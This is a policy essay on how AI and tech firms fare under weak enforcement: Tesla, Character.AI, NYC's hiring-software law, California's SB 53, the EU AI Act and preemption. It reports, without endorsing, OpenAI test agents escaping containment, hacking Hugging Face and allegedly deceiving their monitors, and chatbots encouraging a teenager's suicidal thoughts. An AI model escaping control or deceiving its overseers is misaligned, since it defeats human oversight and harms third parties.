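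Private lawsuits have gone further than regulators. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for his phone. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. The company argued that the driver alone was at fault and said it would appeal.

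Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, is a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can no longer say that a driver is supervising it. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and Tesla certified the Cybercab. The car began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some of the standards do not apply to such a car.

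That resembles Uber's argument in 2016, but this time the company told the agency its position, and a standard for brake pedals is hard to apply to a car that has none. An audit also leaves the cars on the road, unlike a revoked registration. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) reports that in October the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis break the speed limit near schools. The evidence so far is three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

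### Character.AI: no permit to refuse

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and opened their chatbot to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to thousands of characters, many of them invented by other users. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

Shazeer explained the choice of product in interviews that year. He said a chatbot doctor would take a long time to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, whereas a chatbot friend was entertainment and could come out quickly. He also said large companies considered releasing anything fun too risky for their brands. These remarks are good evidence that he valued speed and picked a business cautious rivals were avoiding, but not that he expected to break a law. He was talking about reputation, and in 2022 no American rule required approval for a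 companion chatbot.

Older laws still applied, and their meaning ranged from clear to very uncertain. A federal statute has long required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI did not get that consent. It was an open question whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. Character.AI argued that the output was speech protected by the Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and allowed product defect claims to proceed. The company was entitled to make the argument, and it could not have known in 2022 whether it would be liable.

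That judge was hearing the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described her suit as the first in the country against an AI company over the wrongful death of a child by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, three of them in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). In January 2026, more than three years after the launch, Kentucky became the first state to file such a suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

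By then, Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It made the change in late 2025 and called it more conservative than its competitors' approach, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The private lawsuits had been running for about a year, and no regulator had ordered the change. Pressure from state officials and bad publicity probably contributed, so the change cannot be credited to the lawsuits alone.

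In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders, who had left Google long before, along with part of their team. It also licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, most of which went to investors and staff. Garcia sued two months later. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes the deal as an unusual way of acquiring a company. Google had taken on YouTube's legal risks when it bought that company, but this deal gave it the people and the use of the technology while leaving the legal risk with a smaller company.

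### What the claimants could still recover

Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, including Garcia's. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability. More families have sued since.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business could not have lasted even without the lawsuits. From January to August 2026 it spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff, but its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in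 Delaware* (2026). The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits can close an AI company, but it matters a great deal to anyone with an unpaid claim against this one.

The company held an auction at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology and acquire certain legal claims the company holds. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

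Together the two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024. The Miami verdict against Tesla, for one crash, was more than five times the sale proceeds. Creditors will not receive the full $45 million. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and at that rate it would lose more than $20 million between its bankruptcy filing and the planned completion of the sales on 31 December. Lawyers and any secured lenders are paid first, and injured users then share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

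| Possible payer | Why it might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's remaining estate | It ran the chatbot | About $45 million at most from the sales, with other creditors to pay |
| Its insurers | A liability policy may cover injuries | The policy's limits and exclusions |
| The buyer | It will own the app | It is buying the assets free of old claims |
| Google | Claimants allege that it helped develop the product | It denies any role in designing or running it |
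| The founders | They built and launched it | Claimants must prove personal responsibility |

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the judge agrees, a family could sue the buyer for harm the chatbot does after the sale, but usually not for earlier harm. Courts have made exceptions for people who never had a fair chance to object. In 2016 an appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company that had bought GM's assets, over defects the old company had known about and not disclosed.

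Google is by far the most promising source of money. The Florida judge allowed Garcia's claims against it to proceed, on the theory that it had supplied part of the product and knowingly assisted Character.AI. Google said that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. That defence could still succeed, because no court ruled on it before the settlement. But Character.AI's bankruptcy does not protect Google. In 2024, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel people's claims against a party that is not bankrupt without those people's consent. Shavell's suggestion of making a richer party liable for a company that cannot pay therefore has a real chance of working here, if claimants can prove that Google was involved.

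A group of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the winning bidder was formed the day before it made its opening bid of $10 million. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when a user asked, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

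Character.AI replied that the buyer would run the app, was not a data dealer, and would not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. This answers part of the objection, but it does not cover minors who gave a false age or models that the company may already have trained on minors' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission has twice ordered companies to destroy models built from improperly collected data. A similar order here would protect the children, but it would also reduce what the company can sell and so leave less money for the families suing it.

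### Health software and the word "wellness"

The FDA, the agency that told 23andMe to stop selling its health reports, regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 federal law has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The agency judges intent largely by what the company claims, so two nearly identical chatbots can fall under different rules. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression is a device and may need years of trials, while one marketed as helping people "feel calmer" may need no approval.

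The wellness label invites regulatory arbitrage, though a company may sincerely believe the label fits its product. Whoop, which makes a fitness band, began estimating its users' blood pressure in 2025 and called this a wellness feature. The FDA sent a warning letter that July, arguing that high blood pressure is a disease, that an estimate of blood pressure is inherently a medical measurement, and that a wrong reading could lead someone to skip treatment. Whoop said the agency was exceeding its authority and kept the feature. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to allow some blood pressure estimates as wellness products if the maker does not present them as medical.

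Whoop had disputed the rule openly, and the agency then moved towards the company's view, which suggests that the law was unsettled. Whoop still gained by carrying on after the warning letter, because a rival that had obeyed such a letter would have lost six months of sales.

Woebot Health tried to satisfy the FDA and fared worse. Its chatbot delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression and anxiety. The company closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. Woebot mostly used replies that people had written in advance, which made it safer but duller than newer chatbots, so it may have been losing users anyway. Meanwhile, its potential customers could go to Character.AI and talk to a "therapist" character, which had no FDA authorisation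 and which the site presented as fiction.

Such a disclaimer protects the company more than the user. Two consumer groups that tested a therapist character on Character.AI were told that anything they shared would stay confidential. Someone in distress may well believe that assurance over the disclaimer.

### Medvi: old rules, new tools

The telehealth firm Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online. Outside doctors write the prescriptions and outside pharmacies fill them. Medvi used AI to build much of the rest of the business, including its advertising. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that the firm's early website had shown before-and-after photographs of dieters from elsewhere on the web, with the faces altered. The FDA had already sent Medvi a warning letter in February about how it marketed its drugs.

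These are a newspaper's findings and an agency's allegations, and neither is a court ruling. Medvi can fairly say that licensed doctors decide who gets a prescription. But if the report is accurate, the photographs are hard to explain by uncertainty about the law. Advertisers have had to avoid deceptive pictures for decades. In October 2024, a federal rule took effect that bans testimonials from people who do not exist, including AI-generated testimonials, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

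AI made these rules cheaper to break. A small firm can now produce hundreds of convincing advertisements in a day without hiring a model or a photographer, while an investigator still has to check them one at a time. Each advertisement is therefore less likely to lead to a penalty, even though the rules are clear. This harms customers, who may buy a drug because of results that nobody achieved.

### Utah: permission in stages

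Utah lets companies apply for a temporary exemption from state rules in order to test an AI product under supervision. In one earlier pilot a company's AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. On 5 October 2026 the state went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

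1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient can use it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

The stages limit how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, but how much they prove depends on how many patients they include. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500, so the pilot could easily miss a rare error, such as mistaking a more serious skin disease for acne. That risk is tolerable for acne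 creams, but the same plan would include far too few patients for drugs that can kill.

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so Nolla would still need federal approval if the FDA classified drug-prescribing software as a medical device. A company that starts under Utah's conditions also pays a physician to check every early decision, which removes most of the savings that made the AI attractive. Nolla accepted that cost in return for the legal right to operate. It can treat patients while the state decides, whereas the home-cooking company Josephine ran out of money waiting for California to change its law.

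## Compliance records under laws written for AI

Utah's pilot lets officials see how an AI prescriber performs from its first patient onwards. Most laws written for AI only require companies to publish or report certain information, and they often let each company decide whether the law applies to it. New York City has tried this approach for longer than most governments, in a law about the software employers use to choose whom to hire.

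### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer who uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, post the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that favours one group.

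*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether employers were publishing audits and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Some of the employers had no vacancies in New York at the time, but of the 267 that did, only 14 (5%) had posted an audit, about the same rate as in the full group.

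The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers don't use such tools. Others may have posted an audit where no student found it, or e-mailed their notices after a person applied, which the law allows. The definition of a tool also gives employers a lot of discretion. Under the city's rules, software counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers that use identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

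Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, which the study calls "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. One employer said it had complied by not using its hiring software for New York jobs, so it had no audit to post.

Other employers had a reason not to publish their audits, even at the risk of a fine from the city: a bad result would give a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a hiring method deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. For example, a tool that passes 50% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion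 study, people who carry out these audits said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

That fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. The law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job or one applicant. It gives applicants no right to sue, and the city relied on their complaints to enforce it. People who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

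In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, the same employers the students could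 draw no conclusions about.

The 17 findings are potential violations rather than rulings, and one company may account for several, but they allow a rough estimate of the expected penalty. If the department detects one violation in 17, an employer that doesn't publish its audit for a year would pay about $32,000 on average at the maximum rate. The true figure is lower because the department never reviews most employers. That is a small amount for a large company to pay to keep an embarrassing audit private.

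The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the chance of a penalty may rise. But more inspections would not fix the definition, and an employer could still tell an inspector that a manager gives the score little weight. The law also places no duties on the companies that build and sell the software, although they know far more about it than employers.

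### SB 53: a company's own plan as the rule

California's SB 53 avoids some of these problems because it covers so few companies. It has applied since January 2026, and most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI cannot plausibly claim to fall below either threshold.

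These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The companies must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. If a company discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

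Under California's SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan, but the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described this as a "very light-touch approach". An earlier bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' objections.

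| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Certain kinds of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only after actual harm |
| Risk assessments of models for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

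Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the $1 million maximum applies to each violation, so a company that violated several duties could owe several million dollars.

Even so, the sums are tiny for the companies involved. According to its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The original $10 million would have been about 78 minutes' revenue, so the cut made less difference to the richest developers than it seems. For a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours' revenue.

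A small penalty may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it is much less likely to make a company delay a profitable model. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 1%, releasing it one day sooner would bring in about $1.8 million, more than the largest penalty for a single violation. Under the deterrence condition, the fine by itself therefore gives a developer of that size little reason to wait. Anthropic supported SB 53, and this comparison is not evidence that it has broken the law.

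Outsiders can check whether a company has published its plan, but not much else. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on incidents by January 2027, but the report will combine the cases and leave out names. At a hearing in August 2026, the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

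### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's published plan called for safeguards at that level of risk to guard against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and the company had not put them in place.

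OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its plan was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that a company with an unclear plan should clarify it before releasing the model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be more embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

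OpenAI's explanation may be sincere, because companies do write ambiguous policies. But the law has a weakness, because a company that writes its own rule can write it loosely and then say, with more authority than anyone else, what it meant. The employers in New York have similar freedom to decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them. SB 53 does at least make the company's promise public, so a group like the Midas Project can compare it with what the company does.

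The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, so it depended on the attorney general to act. His office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. That was faster than the state's utilities commission, which fined Uber two years after sending the company its first letter.

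The lawsuit uses two laws that aren't specific to AI. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights, and officials have used it against polluters and makers of dangerous products. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

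Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly. Even if that is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken a reporting rule, because SB 53 requires reports only of certain serious incidents and many of these may have been minor.

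OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical reports it had published since July, and said that it had cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Other companies have disclosed similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but this is a weaker answer to the claim that it misled the public about those precautions.

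The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it counted each California customer who relied on a misleading promise, and there were a million, they would owe $5 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the possibility makes this penalty harder to dismiss than the capped one in SB 53.

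Bonta is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works. The profits may be hard to identify, because testing an unreleased model earns nothing directly. The orders could matter most. If a judge required better isolation and monitoring before certain tests, OpenAI might have to slow its development of new models, which would cost it far more than any likely penalty.

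### Why the state used older laws

The hack did not trigger the reporting rule in SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm on the catastrophic scale the law defines. Nobody has alleged harm of that kind.

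The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, is more arguable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems that monitored them. The law excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it, but a test of hacking skills is not obviously meant to provoke deception. The state would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor could reasonably prefer not to build a major case on that requirement, particularly after another state official had said that the law did not require a report.

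Other parts of SB 53 do not depend on an incident. A company violates the law if it breaks its own safety plan or makes false statements about catastrophic risks, and Bonta's allegations come close to both. He may still be able to cite such a violation as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law. The remedies probably explain his choice of the older laws better than any gap in SB 53's duties. SB 53 offers the state a civil penalty of up to $1 million, while the older laws also let it seek court orders and profits.

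Florida made a similar choice when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, relying on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law, which judges have developed through their decisions. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to Boone. These lawsuits are good evidence that AI companies cannot assume that no law applies to them just because there are few laws about AI.

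General laws don't tell a company in advance exactly what to do, and a court can take many years to decide what counts as unfair or as a nuisance. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the nuisance case that grew out of its suit didn't end until 2019, with a settlement of $305 million. General laws also depend on somebody discovering the problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident itself and let outside researchers investigate, but Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been.

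Wiener believes his vetoed 2024 bill would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. He wrote the bill, so he has an interest in saying this, and an auditor might have missed the faults in OpenAI's test environment. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have helped, because they were not due to begin until 2030.

OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. But in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company counting on a gap in the law would not normally ask legislators to close it, though OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity, the duty it proposed was narrow, and a new rule would bind its competitors too.

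### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. It came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. A company that uses AI for a prohibited purpose can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The same maximum applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission supervises those developers directly. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

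| Law | Who can seek a penalty | Maximum penalty | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | New York City | $1,500 per violation per day | Few, because the city relied on complaints |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | None comparable to those below |
| California's unfair competition law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Court orders and restitution |
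| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can demand information, restrict a model or have it withdrawn |

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026. Four months with that power is too short to judge its enforcement, given that Ireland's regulator took six years over a single inquiry into Google. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Member states were supposed to name these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline.

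The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including the kind of hiring software that Local Law 144 covers. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the duties would begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

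This delay is defensible, because a company cannot easily follow an unfinished standard. But an employer that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little over a rival that did nothing, and both may now expect the next deadline to move as well.

The Act's reporting rules also have a gap much like California's. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, but the Act defines these mainly by serious harm to people, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. It also generally excludes the testing of a model before release. If an unreleased model carried out a hack that did limited damage, its developer could therefore argue that the Act does not require a report. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused.

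Larger fines will not deter companies that Europe cannot force to pay. The EU AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its business. Clearview could now face a fine of €35 million, but it has already ignored about €100 million in European penalties and has little reason to pay this one.

### Federal preemption

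Congress could make SB 53 and Local Law 144 unenforceable by passing a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws his administration considered too burdensome. Such an order can put pressure on states, but it cannot repeal their laws.

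In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal statute that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalising developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new agency to regulate AI.

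OpenAI has suggested a different path to a national rule, in which states pass similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into one standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, favours a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expected an opportunity in early 2027, The Next Web reported. Congress was deadlocked on the subject in August 2026, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI when Mission Local examined SB 53 after the hack. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

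Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for the same model. Keeping track of them is hardest for small companies, which can't hire as many lawyers as large ones. A model developed in California affects people everywhere, which is a good argument for having a national government decide how safe it must be. Some people who want strict rules agree. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed Wiener's first bill, told Mission Local that he preferred a federal institute with power to regulate how companies train their models.

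Opponents object that Congress may remove the state rules without replacing them with anything comparable. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Ride-hailing is a discouraging precedent, because most states overrode their cities' power to regulate it. California's SB 53 likewise bars cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

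Whether one national law would be stronger than state laws depends largely on who could enforce it. Congress can set a national rule and still let state attorneys general sue over violations, as it did in the children's privacy law that Kentucky has used against Character.AI. Companies could outlast a single federal agency with few staff more easily than dozens of state attorneys general, even if the agency could impose larger fines. Timing also matters, because if a federal law cancelled state rules at once but its own duties began two years later, companies would not have to obey either in the meantime.

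The prospect of preemption can weaken a state law before Congress votes. A company that sees a 20% chance of Congress cancelling a rule and its penalties has reason to discount those penalties, just as the company in the earlier worked example did when it hoped for a favourable law. The discount would be smaller for penalties under general laws, which the White House's recommendations would not preempt. California could presumably still sue OpenAI for misleading its customers. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests unreleased models regulates the development of AI, which the recommendations would stop states from doing.

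## Moral and democratic arguments for and against breaking weak rules

A company that asks Congress to override a state's AI law is using the political process. If it ignores the state law in the meantime, it needs a different justification, and scholars disagree about whether one exists. A rule can be hard to enforce and still deserve obedience, so weak enforcement does not settle the question. Most of this debate is about Uber and Airbnb, and only a few writers have extended it to AI.

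### Hughes: relying on property law while breaking business rules

Hughes (2021), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, makes a detailed moral case against companies that openly break a rule in the hope of making it a dead letter. The argument has five steps:

1. Every business needs other people to leave its premises, equipment and bank accounts alone, so its managers must insist on respect for property.
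2. It is unfair to insist on this while refusing to respect other people's property.
3. Much of the property a modern business relies on exists only because of law. Nobody owns shares or a bank balance by nature. Asking others to respect such property therefore means asking them to obey the law that allocates it.
4. Business regulation belongs to the same body of law, because it sets the terms on which owners may use their property to compete.
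5. A company that gains an advantage by breaking a regulation therefore violates its competitors' legal rights while relying on its own.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Hughes illustrates it with Pennsylvania's drinking age. A parent who serves wine to a 20-year-old child at home breaks the law but takes nothing from anyone. A bar that serves the same person gains an advantage over bars that check ages. A critic could reply that losing customers to a rival that breaks the law is a harm but not a loss of property. Hughes concedes that the law may not treat it as a loss of property and that the other bars may be unable to sue. The complaint of unfairness doesn't depend on calling it one, because the honest bars still bear a burden that the other bar avoids.

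Uber is an example of the inconsistency Hughes has in mind. Before it offered rides in private cars, it lobbied local governments to prosecute Lyft and SideCar for doing so, according to Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024). Kalanick called each Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber then copied the service, citing regulators' failure to act against its rivals. Hughes's companion paper, *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, rejects that kind of excuse for breaking laws that directly define rights over resources. It holds that managers must obey these laws even if their competitors don't and the business fails as a result. That is a lot to ask of managers, and it could leave a market to the least scrupulous companies unless officials also enforce these laws.

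### Unjust rules and the three conditions

Hughes accepts that people may break clearly unjust laws, and that a business would deserve the customers it won by ignoring a segregation law. A company might argue that taxi regulations are unjust too, while the law against stealing its computers is just. Hughes answers that any sizeable business depends on some legal rights that thoughtful people consider unjust. The business needs those people to respect its rights anyway, so it owes the same respect to rules it dislikes.

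A company that wants to change the law has a better reply, which is that it would tolerate other people breaking rules for the same purpose, even at its own expense. Hughes admits that this position is consistent, but answers it with an argument about democracy. He imagines Jane, who thinks walkers should be free to cross private land and encourages others to trespass until it becomes normal. Trespass law depends on voluntary compliance, so a small minority can end it in practice. Landowners might have won a public debate, but Jane's method makes the debate irrelevant. Similarly, if 10% of a city's people ignored its limits on short-term lets, hotel owners could persuade the other 90% and still change nothing.

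The short-term rental example is weaker now than when Hughes wrote. He thought officials could hardly enforce limits on these rentals without "draconian surveillance", but New York later enforced its limits by making websites verify hosts' registrations. A majority that wants a rule can sometimes get it enforced, though New York took twelve years to do so after the 2011 state law.

Hughes concludes that a company has a conclusive duty to obey a business regulation, and not just a reason that other reasons might outweigh, when three conditions hold:

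- The company relies on other people's respect for property interests that are large or complex.
- Well-informed people reasonably think that the regulation is just.
- The political process gives all citizens a meaningful opportunity to influence the law through rational persuasion.

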